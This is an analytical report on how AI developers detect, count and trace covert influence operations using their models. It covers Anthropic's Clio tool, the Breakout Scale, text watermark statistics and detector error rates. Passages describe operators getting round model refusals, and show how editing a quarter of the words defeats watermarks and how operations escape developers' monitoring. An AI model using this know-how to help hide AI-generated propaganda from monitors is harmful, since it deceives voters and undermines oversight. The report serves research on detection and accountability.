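Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI warned of an operation that had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed to a user in the Central African Republic who produced daily pro-Russian material for a radio station. Anthropic identified both operations only after the tips, and it gave the radio operation a higher impact rating than any other case it graded, so a developer's own monitoring can evidently miss an important case.

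### Counting use in bulk

Investigations like these produce a list of bad cases. To find out how common such cases are, a developer must count them across all its users, which requires software to go through an enormous number of private conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this without showing analysts the conversations.

Clio has a model summarise each conversation in a large sample, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, since describing a tiny group might reveal who is in it. Analysts then see the topic and size of each remaining group.

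A developer can use such a tool to count conversations about an election, by language and week, or to count types of task. In an invented example, the developer analyses a million conversations and finds 8,000 about an election, 200 of which ask for batches of short comments in different voices. It can then report that 1 in 5,000 conversations makes this kind of request.

That figure would still not show how common covert political use is. The 200 conversations might come from party volunteers and a teacher preparing a class exercise, as well as from covert operators. Other operators' conversations would be in groups that nobody thought to examine. For example, Clio would probably have grouped the Chinese official who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports with people editing documents for work.

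The privacy rule would also hide a group of very similar requests that all came from one account, however much text they produced, because the group would have too few users. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles, so a developer should count text as well as conversations and users. Otherwise, one automated account will count no more than one person asking about polling hours.

Anthropic's investigators combine Clio with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This helps with influence operations because a reviewer can notice a pattern across fifty requests even when no single request looks suspicious. Anthropic (2025) says the two techniques and its classifiers helped it detect and ban users including one who sold influence services and used Claude to run over a hundred social media bot accounts. To support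 a claim about prevalence, a developer would also have to publish totals. Anthropic published none with its nine influence cases, and OpenAI published none with its reports of February, June and August 2026.

### How much of each operation the model wrote

In some operations, a model wrote most of what the public saw. LKM's system had Claude rewrite real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The articles appeared in about 20 languages and focused on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, although thousands of articles were already online. The Bangladeshi user generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. The user also had Claude write 1,500 image descriptions,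 which another company's model probably turned into pictures, since Claude could not generate images.

The model did much less in an operation that OpenAI exposed in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how users in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting articles from the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the articles. Investigators checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work already on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name, including a piece on migration attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and the models had not written its reports on individual countries either.

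The figure of 34 out of 36 is unusually useful for a threat report because it gives a total as well as a count, and because outsiders can do similar checks on a public website. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute said it was a legitimate think tank. Journalists had no such way to check what the Russian users had typed into ChatGPT.

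In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more operations, including the Russian one in Latin America whose staff used ChatGPT to update their bosses. It worked through a front organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), those updates were the main use, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign content with its models. But Antoniuk reports that they also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, and that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Anyone who sorted this operation's prompts by type would conclude that it was mostly office work, even though a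 handful of forged documents may have mattered more than all the rest.

The other operation came from Iran. Its operators used the names of seven invented journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Antoniuk writes that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, including republished ones, in roughly a dozen outlets. The earliest dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, a figure that limits its usual audience there but doesn't measure how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

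The Iranian network used ChatGPT to improve long drafts and prepare pitches to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network posted more after war broke out in 2026. The war may also have made editors keener to take articles on the subject. Without ChatGPT, editors might have rejected the drafts as clumsy, or corrected the English and published them anyway. OpenAI's logs contain the drafts before and after editing, so they are good evidence of what the model changed, but not of whether those changes got an article published.

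Usage records alone may not show even what share of a media outlet's output involved the developer's model. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media, including one who wrote captions and scripts for live broadcasts. It confirmed that some of the material had gone on air. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, because it could count what Claude wrote but not everything the outlets published.

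### The breakout scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to compare the impact of such different operations. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and grades how far an operation's content travels from the accounts that first posted it. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, published it in 2020, and its author, Ben Nimmo, is now OpenAI's principal investigator.

| Category | What it means | Example from the 2026 reports |
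|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its original circle | The Kenyan tweets (Anthropic) |
| 2 | The content is on several platforms, with little sign that real people picked it up | LKM's fake news sites (Anthropic) |
| 3 | The content is on several platforms and reaches several real communities | The Burke Institute, at the lower end (OpenAI), and Rybar, at the top (OpenAI) |
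| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | The Godsin articles (OpenAI) and the Central African radio operation (Anthropic) |
| 5 | Prominent people amplify it | The Russian front in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call to violence | None of the cases above |

Investigators can apply the scale quickly, using only public evidence. But it rates campaigns by the route their content takes, so a campaign with a large audience can rate lower than one with a small audience. OpenAI put the campaign for the alleged cult leader at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had carried some of its articles, even though its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel but stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI had not seen mainstream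 news outlets amplify its content.

The two companies also seem to apply the categories differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. In an earlier case, OpenAI used Category 2 for activity on multiple platforms with little evidence that real people had picked up the content or shared it widely. By that wording, the Bangladeshi operation also belongs in Category 2. OpenAI's rating in the earlier case covered only the public part of that operation, because it did not have enough evidence to assess the covert part.

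The more serious problem for a developer's claim about its own contribution is that the scale grades the whole operation. The Russian front is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, yet local employees did much of the published research themselves. Claude helped to write or polish the Kenyan tweets, which got the lowest grade on the scale. Neither a developer nor its critics can therefore cite the grades as evidence of how much its model contributed. The grades also don't measure persuasion. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) points out that generative AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better, but that this doesn't settle whether they sway public opinion.

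A rise in grades over time is hard to interpret. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated higher than 2. A Category 5 operation in 2026 could mean that the threat has grown, but it could also reflect better investigations or a different choice of cases to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

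Low grades are also ambiguous because a developer can detect an operation while its staff are still preparing it. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. If the ban caused the poor reach, the low grade is evidence that the safeguard worked, not that the model would have been of little use to the operators, who might have found an audience later.

### When the evidence comes from the operators

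Some figures on impact come from people with a reason to exaggerate. The clearest example is the Malaysian election case in Anthropic's report. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to what its documents called a "military-grade" system for political operations. The company had used Claude to build tools that ran about a thousand fake X accounts and used real census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

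The system's dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify the number because it came from the operator's own software. Even an accurate number would be hard to interpret, because the software could generate artificial views, and one request was for a million of them for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread to real communities, and it placed the operation in Category 2.

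Staff reporting to a boss have similar incentives. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian operatives in Latin America claimed news outlets had picked up their false stories. Investigators can check a claim like that against published articles, but claims about the effects of harassment are harder to check. The Chinese user whose planning request ChatGPT refused also described a campaign to file thousands of false complaints against a dissident, Hui Bo, and claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result. OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted, but it could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints or that they caused the restriction.

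An operator's figures are more credible when they are embarrassing. The same user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. That is a success rate below 0.3%, by a fairly modest standard. The user had every reason to make the work look effective, so the true rate is unlikely to be much higher, at least for that unit.

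### What threat reports leave out

These reports cover only the operations that a developer caught and chose to describe. Anthropic's nine influence cases could have come from twenty investigations or two thousand, and its judgement that most of the content drew little real engagement applies only to the content it found. The reports also give no detection rate, which has to be estimated with separate tests because investigators can't count what they missed.

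Developers have good reasons to leave uncertain cases out of their reports. A false accusation could harm an honest campaign, and a vague one wouldn't help other companies much. But if a developer found nine operations it could prove and ninety it only suspected, a report on the nine alone would give a very misleading idea of the scale. Reporting the number of suspected cases, without names, would avoid most of the harm to innocent people.

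Many people also reach a model through another company's product, and the developer may then see only that company's account. Anthropic found influence operators using third-party services that hid their network addresses. In one of its hacking cases, criminals stole the key that a company's software used to access an AI model, and they used it for about three weeks. Such use would look like a paying customer's ordinary activity in the model developer's logs. A report that covers only the developer's direct customers can therefore miss some of the most careful operators.

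Other parts of an operation may run on a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes Russian operators who used other companies' tools to make videos when they returned, a year after OpenAI first exposed them. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Gemini, Google's model, and only Google would have a record of what Gemini produced.

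Developers' reports are hard to combine because they have no common format. Anthropic labels the groups it investigates with numbers, OpenAI gives operations nicknames, and Microsoft uses its own names. Anthropic had to explain that the hackers it calls GTG-20006 match a group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, and that Microsoft had described one of their methods under the name CaptiveCrunch. For influence operations, the overlap can be harder to spot. Anthropic linked its Central African radio case to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI's evidence suggested a connection between Politology and the front in Latin America. Someone adding up the two companies' cases would count two operations, with no indication that the same organisation may have been behind both.

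Developers may also have a stake in the subject of a report. OpenAI's June report covered Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, and CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which has sought money to build such centres, is not a neutral party. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to the centres, and it gave the activity a low rating. Still, a company that chooses which cases to publish can draw more attention to some kinds of manipulation than others, even if it reports every one accurately.

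### Figures a useful report would contain

To support a claim about a developer's contribution, a report would need totals as well as accounts of individual cases. The table shows the minimum such a report might include for one election, using invented numbers.

| Figure | What readers could learn from it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that the logs cover | How much of the model's use the other figures describe | 80% of requests came from direct customers and 15% through other companies; the developer kept no logs of the remaining 5% |
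| Accounts screened, flagged and reviewed | How hard the developer looked | Software screened 50 million accounts and flagged 60,000; staff reviewed 3,000 |
| Results of the reviews, including uncertain ones | Whether the published cases are most of the suspicious ones | 120 accounts confirmed as covert, 400 suspected, 2,480 cleared |
| How each operation first came to light | How far the developer relied on others | Own monitoring found six operations and tips led to three |
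| Results of detection tests | How often investigators find a known case | They found 14 of 20 operations that testers had staged |
| Text produced, and matches in public | How much of the output left the developer's service | The nine operations produced 90,000 texts; a search for a random 2,000 found 300 online |
| Views of all the matched posts | Whether one success hides many failures | The median post had 40 views and the highest had 90,000 |
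| Source of each claim about impact | Which claims rest on the operators' word | Two of the nine operations have no other evidence of impact |
| Other models in use | How much of each operation other developers might see | Five of the nine also used another company's model |

A reader can use these figures to make estimates that no collection of case studies allows. The search found 15% of the sampled texts online, which suggests that operators published about 13,500 of the 90,000 with their wording intact. The total published would be higher, because the search would miss edited versions and posts in private groups. Nobody reviewed 57,000 of the flagged accounts. If only 1 in 100 of those were covert, the developer would have missed 570 accounts, nearly five times as many as it confirmed.

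The table has a row on views because an average or a single striking example can mislead in either direction. Readers would have thought the batch of Rybar posts a success if OpenAI had published only the most-viewed one, and a complete failure if it had published only the least-viewed. Ideally, a developer would publish the whole distribution of views and the number of followers each account had.

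A record of what operators did after each refusal would also help, as the Takaichi case suggests. When Claude declined to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the user attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system.

Developers could object that such a report would help operators evade detection. Totals reveal little, but a breakdown of the staged tests might show which tactics work, so a developer could reasonably share that part only with an auditor. The effect on the developer's reputation is a bigger obstacle. Suppose one company reviews 3,000 accounts and finds nine operations, while another reviews 100 and finds one. The second will get better press coverage, although it found more operations per account reviewed and may have just stopped looking. Comparing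 these rates could also mislead if the second company started with its most suspicious accounts, so developers would also have to state how they chose the accounts they reviewed.

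## Can AI content found in public be traced to the model that made it?

Investigators who rely on usage records start with a prompt and have to find out what happened to the answer. An auditor who wants to know how much election content came from one model has to start instead with public posts and trace them back. The auditor can look for a mark the developer added, compare the posts with answers the developer stored, or judge from the writing itself.

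### Signed metadata on files

The most direct evidence is a signed note attached to a file. The main standard for such notes is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which media and technology organisations support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under C2PA, the software that makes a file adds a manifest, a list of statements about the file's origin, any edits and any use of AI. A cryptographic signature ties the manifest to the file, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the statements have changed. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images in 2024. Claude now attaches it to image files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

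A valid manifest is nearly ideal for model attribution, because it names a company and doesn't depend on statistics. But the C2PA specifications claim only that checking software can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to certain parts of the file, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). A valid manifest doesn't establish that a picture shows a real event, or that Claude made a picture signed by Anthropic, since a user may only have asked Claude to convert the file to another format.

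The main weakness of a manifest is that it is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't include it, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that some social media sites remove metadata when users upload a file. A meme on X may therefore have no manifest even if nobody tried to hide where it came from. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing manifest would be suspicious only if nearly all files had one, including ordinary photographs. As a remedy, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends hiding a watermark in the image that points to a fuller record stored elsewhere. None of this helps with text that someone pastes into a post, because there is no file to attach a manifest to.

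### How a text watermark works

A developer can mark text by hiding a pattern in the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the text fits it.

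In the simplest kind of watermark, the key divides the possible words at each step into a favoured list and the rest, and the model leans towards the favoured list. To test a text of T words, the detector counts the number g that came from the favoured list and compares it with the number expected by chance:

z = (g − pT) / √(T p (1 − p))

Here p is the share of favoured words that unmarked text would contain by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical size of a random fluctuation, so z measures how large the surplus is relative to a typical fluctuation.

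Suppose p is 0.5 and 60% of the words in a marked text are favoured. A text of 200 words then has 120 favoured words, compared with the 100 expected by chance, so z is 20 / √50, or about 2.8. Unmarked text would score that high only about once in 350 tries. A text of 50 words has 30 favoured words, compared with the 25 expected by chance, so z is only about 1.4. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in ten. The mark is equally strong in both texts, but the shorter one has too few words to rule out chance. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a text has to be four times as long to double z.

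Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and chooses one through a knockout tournament, using scores derived from the key. Detection can still use much the same statistical test. For SynthID-Text, *TextSeal* (2026) subtracts the score expected by chance from the total score and divides the result by the score's typical fluctuation.

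Length matters just as much in practice. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, because no public tool can test the systems that companies use. OpenAI released figures for its own watermark in October, as reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). *RMCW* (2026) and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) present experimental watermarks. The table shows the share of marked texts that each detector found.

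| Watermark | Shorter texts | 200 tokens | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, open-source version (Nemecek and colleagues) | – | 39% | 56–59% at 400 tokens |
| OpenAI's watermark (Rijo) | – | About 80% | – |
| *RMCW* | 55.5% at 100 tokens | 87.6% | 96% at 300 tokens |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | 25–33% at 50 tokens, 49–54% at 100 | – | – |

The first three rows use a threshold intended to limit false flags to 1% of unmarked texts. The tests used different models and texts, so they don't show which watermark is best. But even at 200 tokens, longer than many social media posts, the detectors missed between an eighth and three-fifths of the marked texts.

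Editing weakens the signal more than the share of changed words would suggest. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, explain why for random word substitutions. Whether a word counts as favoured depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the test for the next few. If the key uses the four preceding words, as SynthID-Text generally does, a word still carries the signal only when it and those four are unchanged. After someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of words meet that condition. In the 200-word example, the share of favoured words would fall from 60% to about 52.4%, and z from 2.8 to 0.7. In OpenAI's own figures, its detector's success rate on 200-token passages similarly drops from about 80% to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

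A watermark is good evidence that a particular developer's model helped produce a text, but not that the model composed it. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude translated a propagandist's article, the translation would carry the full mark because Claude chose every word, but if Claude only corrected the grammar, there might be no detectable mark. The strength of a watermark therefore depends on how many words the model chose, which can be very different from how much it helped the operation.

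An auditor comparing several developers would also need a separate detector for each one, because each developer uses its own key. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, nearly 5% of human texts will set off at least one.

### When there is no watermark

Text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's text may have no detectable mark if the passage is too short, if someone has rewritten or translated it, or if it dates from before the model supported marking. Some older Claude models also mark text unreliably under unusual settings.

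Other developers mark less of their output. According to Rijo, in October OpenAI was offering watermarks as an option to companies that build on its models, and was weeks away from marking ChatGPT's text in the EU. An operator outside the EU, for example in Moscow or Manila, may therefore still get unmarked text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The EU's code of practice asks its signatories to mark only texts longer than 200 tokens, which leaves out many social media posts (the section on the law covers these duties).

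The largest gap in tracing is text from open-weight models. The software adds this kind of watermark as it picks each word, and people who run a model on their own computers control that software, so the developer cannot make them keep the watermark. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them, so a developer could be blamed for text its model never produced.

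A missing watermark can be weak evidence that a person wrote a post. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 posts, and 200 of those came from models that add watermarks. Detectors find 160 of the 200 and wrongly flag five posts by people. AI wrote 340 of the remaining 835 posts, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a post came from AI only from 50% to 41%.

A developer can learn somewhat more from the absence of its own watermark if it marked all of its model's output and the posts are long and mostly unedited. Even then, it could rule out only its own service as the source. If it also released the model's files, any number of unmarked posts might come from copies of the model.

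### Matching posts to stored answers

A developer that keeps its model's answers can compare them with public posts. For example, it can break each answer into short overlapping runs of words, then look for posts that share an unusual number of these runs. For pictures, it can use a fingerprint, a compact description that software can still match after the picture's resolution changes or its metadata is removed.

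Matching gives the developer more information than any other method, because a match identifies a particular account, time and prompt. But a post may match the model's answer because a user pasted the existing post into ChatGPT and asked for a spelling check. To rule this out, the developer has to read the prompt and check whether the post or the answer came first. Short, common phrases can also match by coincidence, since plenty of the billions of stored answers will contain "every vote counts".

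OpenAI's search for the Rybar posts started with one user's prompt. To measure its model's share of election content, the company would instead have to look up a random sample of public posts in its records. It would also need to know how often this search misses text the model wrote. It could estimate that by adding text it knows the model wrote to the sample, edited roughly as real operators edit it, and counting how much of it the search finds.

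Matching works only for answers the developer has kept. It can't find text from an open-weight copy, a customer whose records the developer deletes, or another company's model. It also raises a privacy problem, since the developer would have to store and search the writing of millions of people who have nothing to do with influence operations.

### Telling models apart by style

Even without a mark or a stored copy, the writing itself may suggest which model produced it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They asked five AI models which company's model had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates or web access. The three best, two Claude models and one Gemini model, named the right company for at least 97% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic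 and Google models.

They pointed to habits of style to explain their answers. They described GPT's writing as full of hedges and aphorisms, and Claude's as drily witty, with spaces around its dashes. Gemini tended to pile up adjectives and invent sources for its news stories. The results are impressive, but the texts were complete articles and stories, which contain far more evidence than a one-line reply on X.

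The same three models did much worse on texts from the other eight companies, identifying the right company for 12% to 35% of them. They rarely identified the exact model. Even the best, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

For a developer trying to show that its contribution is small, the pattern of mistakes is more worrying than their number. The three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports of distillation, in which one company's model is trained on the output of another's and picks up its style.

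These errors could inflate a developer's apparent share. In a hypothetical sample, Claude wrote 1% of the posts and Kimi K3 wrote 5%. A classifier that recognises 98% of Claude's posts but also attributes 89% of Kimi's to Claude would put Claude's share at about 5.4%, more than five times the true figure. The risk is realistic for influence operations, since Chinese units have reportedly tried Qwen models. Correcting for these errors across many models is part of dividing a total among its sources, which the next section covers.

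Researchers also build classifiers for this task. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) made five versions of a language model, each adapted to the writing of one model family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their system, ATLAS, checks word by word which version would have been most likely to produce the text. It limits how much any single word can count, so one odd phrase can't decide the result.

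ATLAS correctly identified the model family behind a text 99.7% of the time when it had trained on that kind of text and that model version. Its accuracy fell to 98.0% on new kinds of text, 84.3% on newer model versions, and 74.3% when both were new. Random guessing among its five families would get 20%. An election auditor would nearly always face new text and new versions together, since developers release new models every few months and campaigns write about new topics. ATLAS also always picks one of the five families, so it misidentifies any text from a sixth.

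Rewriting the text reduces accuracy further. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of eight models wrote an answer. The best standard version was right 81% of the time on the original answers. Accuracy fell to 56% after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and formatting. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so style survives a good deal of rewriting. But a method that is wrong 44% of the time is too unreliable to justify accusing a company.

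### Detecting AI text of any kind

Many commercial detectors test only whether AI wrote a text, not which model wrote it. These tools had a poor reputation for years. Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, and that researchers found such detectors flagged non-native English writers' work as AI-generated unusually often. These errors would be especially harmful in politics, where they could discredit immigrants who speak up about a campaign.

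Today's detectors are much better, at least on long English texts. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on 24 collections of documents that averaged about 750 words. It caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and flagged none of 9,687 texts written by people. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram's maker, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did about equally well in the same test, with one false alarm.

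Detectors sometimes disagree because they define AI prose differently. If a campaign worker writes a speech and asks ChatGPT to tidy it, Desai and colleagues' test counts the result as AI prose, however light the edit. Pangram does so only if the model changed the speech by more than a certain amount. Two accurate detectors could therefore report quite different totals for the same campaign.

Any detector that relies on style also has a mathematical limit. Delbianco and colleagues cite a result based on d, which measures how different AI and human writing are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text is at most ½ + d − d²/2. If d were 0.2, even the best possible detector would rank the pair correctly no more than 68% of the time. For long articles, d is evidently close to 1, but for posts of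 a few words it must be much smaller, because people and models will often write the same thing.

### One post or a whole network

Accusing an account of using a particular model requires near certainty about that account's posts. A detector that makes many errors can still be used to estimate the model's share of all posts, as long as its error rates are known.

Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged posts are a mixture of correct and mistaken ones, so:

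flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 10,000 posts and it flags 3% of them. If its false-positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 80%, the true share is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. If its false-positive rate is 3%, the true share is zero, because mistakes alone would produce that many flags. An auditor who measured the false-positive rate on news articles could easily be off by two percentage points when applying the detector to short posts.

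A correct estimate of 2.5% still doesn't identify which posts AI wrote. In this sample, AI wrote about 250 posts, and the detector flags 200 of them. It also flags about 98 of the other 9,750. Roughly a third of the flagged posts were therefore written by people, so publishing a list of the flagged accounts would be a serious mistake.

An error in the sensitivity can matter just as much. The 80% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate in the example are close to OpenAI's figures for unedited 200-token passages. If operators had changed a quarter of the words in every post, the sensitivity would be nearer 17%, and if the detector still flagged 3% of posts, the true share would be 12.5%. A developer that assumed nobody edits its model's text would understate its share by a factor of five. To avoid this, it would have to test its detector on text edited the way operators edit it. It might learn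 how they edit by comparing its logs with the posts it has managed to match.

### AI in American candidates' campaigns

In November 2026, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber at the University of Washington published *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, one of the largest attempts so far to measure AI content in elections. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor between 2023 and 2025. They gathered text from campaign websites, posts and images from the candidates' X accounts, and emails from a public archive. They could calculate an AI score for only about 7,100 of the candidates on the list, because they couldn't find a website or account for many of the others.

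For text, they used Pangram version 3 and counted anything it labelled "AI" or "Mixed". They left out samples shorter than 70 tokens, which Pangram can't handle. For images, they asked GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, whether each picture was AI-generated.

| Content | Samples | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Website text | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Text of X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
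| All text | 29,996 | 7.6% |
| Website images | 464 | 10.5% |
| Images on X | 104,098 | 6.1% |
| All images | 104,562 | 6.1% |

The figure for website images is not typical, because the researchers collected those only from candidates whose text Pangram had already flagged.

The text figures are fairly credible, although the researchers relied on others' evaluations of Pangram and did not test it on campaign text. If version 3 is nearly as accurate as Desai and colleagues found version 4.1 to be, the true share would be close to the flagged 7.6%. The results for X posts are less certain, since the posts averaged only 125 tokens and Pangram works best on texts of more than 100 words.

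The image results are much weaker. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. It agreed with the earlier labels 78.3% of the time, with 16.5% false negatives and 5.2% false positives. These add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 340 images. If so, the model missed about a third of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary ones, or 10%.

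A false-positive rate of 10% is higher than the 6.1% of campaign images that the detector flagged, so the corrected share of AI images is zero. Campaigns surely posted some AI images. The false-positive rate must have been lower on their photographs than on the test set, or the detector would have flagged more of them, but nobody knows how much lower. With a sensitivity of two-thirds, the true share could be anywhere from zero, if the detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of ordinary images, to about 9%, if it wrongly flagged none.

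#### The rise from 2023 to 2025

The researchers gave each campaign a "magnitude" score from 0 to 1, which combines Pangram's scores for the text, weighted by length, with the share of images flagged. The average for state house candidates rose from 0.055 in 2023 to 0.057 in 2024 and 0.076 in 2025. Over the same years, the average rose from 0.024 to 0.055 to 0.089 for state senate candidates and from 0.029 to 0.060 to 0.062 for mayoral candidates. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was statistically significant for state house, state senate and US House candidates, and the increase from 2023 to 2024 was significant for mayoral candidates.

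A rise over time is better evidence than the level in any one year, because a detector that makes the same mistakes every year can't create a trend by itself. But part of the change may reflect which states were voting, since 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024, compared with four in 2023 and two in 2025. The US House average more than doubled in 2025, from 0.062 to 0.135, but only 12 candidates ran that year, all in special elections. The websites were also undated, and the researchers collected many of them long after the vote, so some text may have been written after the election it is counted under. Campaigns' use of AI very likely grew over the period, but how fast is uncertain.

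Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower on average. Candidates for Congress scored somewhat higher than those for state legislatures, and Republicans very slightly higher than Democrats.

#### Disclosure and state laws

Almost none of the campaigns said they had used AI. The researchers found one website with a general statement that it contained AI content. They also checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or by X. Some of those images may have been ordinary photographs that the detector got wrong and that needed no disclosure. The lack of disclosure on websites is more convincing because Pangram makes fewer mistakes than the image detector.

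Spending records did not supply the missing information. In the federal and state reports that the researchers checked, 129 of the candidates listed payments for AI tools, mostly for outreach and office work. The detectors found no AI content from 48% of them. Candidates who used free tools, or hired consultants who used AI, would not appear in these records.

Twenty-six states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. Most of these laws require a label on deceptive content, and a few prohibit it. The researchers compared candidates before and after a law took effect in their state, adjusting for national changes from year to year, and found no measurable effect across all candidates. Candidates for federal office used modestly less AI under such a law, but candidates for state and local office did not. The researchers warn that the federal result doesn't prove the laws changed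 behaviour. In a separate analysis, candidates whose state had enacted a law by the election year had slightly more AI content than those whose state had not. Few of the laws cover routine campaign writing, so if most of the flagged material was of that kind, the lack of a clear effect is unsurprising.

#### What a developer could take from it

The study doesn't identify the model behind any text or image, so it can't show how much came from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer. The closest evidence is the spending records, which show that 14 candidates paid OpenAI and one paid Anthropic, but not what any of them produced. A researcher could run a style classifier on the roughly 2,300 flagged texts. It would probably identify long texts from the three largest American developers' models, but also misattribute some Chinese models' texts to those developers.

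If AI had a part in about 8% of the sampled text, no single developer's model can have written more than about 8% of it, even though the study doesn't identify which models were used. A developer could cite this limit, and calculating it requires no access to anyone's logs. The limit applies to the sampled text, not to how many people read it, and the study didn't cover video.

It also applies only to campaigns that published under a candidate's name. The researchers started with lists of candidates and looked up their official websites and accounts. This method would have missed the fake accounts that attacked Sanae Takaichi. Estimating AI's share of covert content would first require finding the covert accounts.

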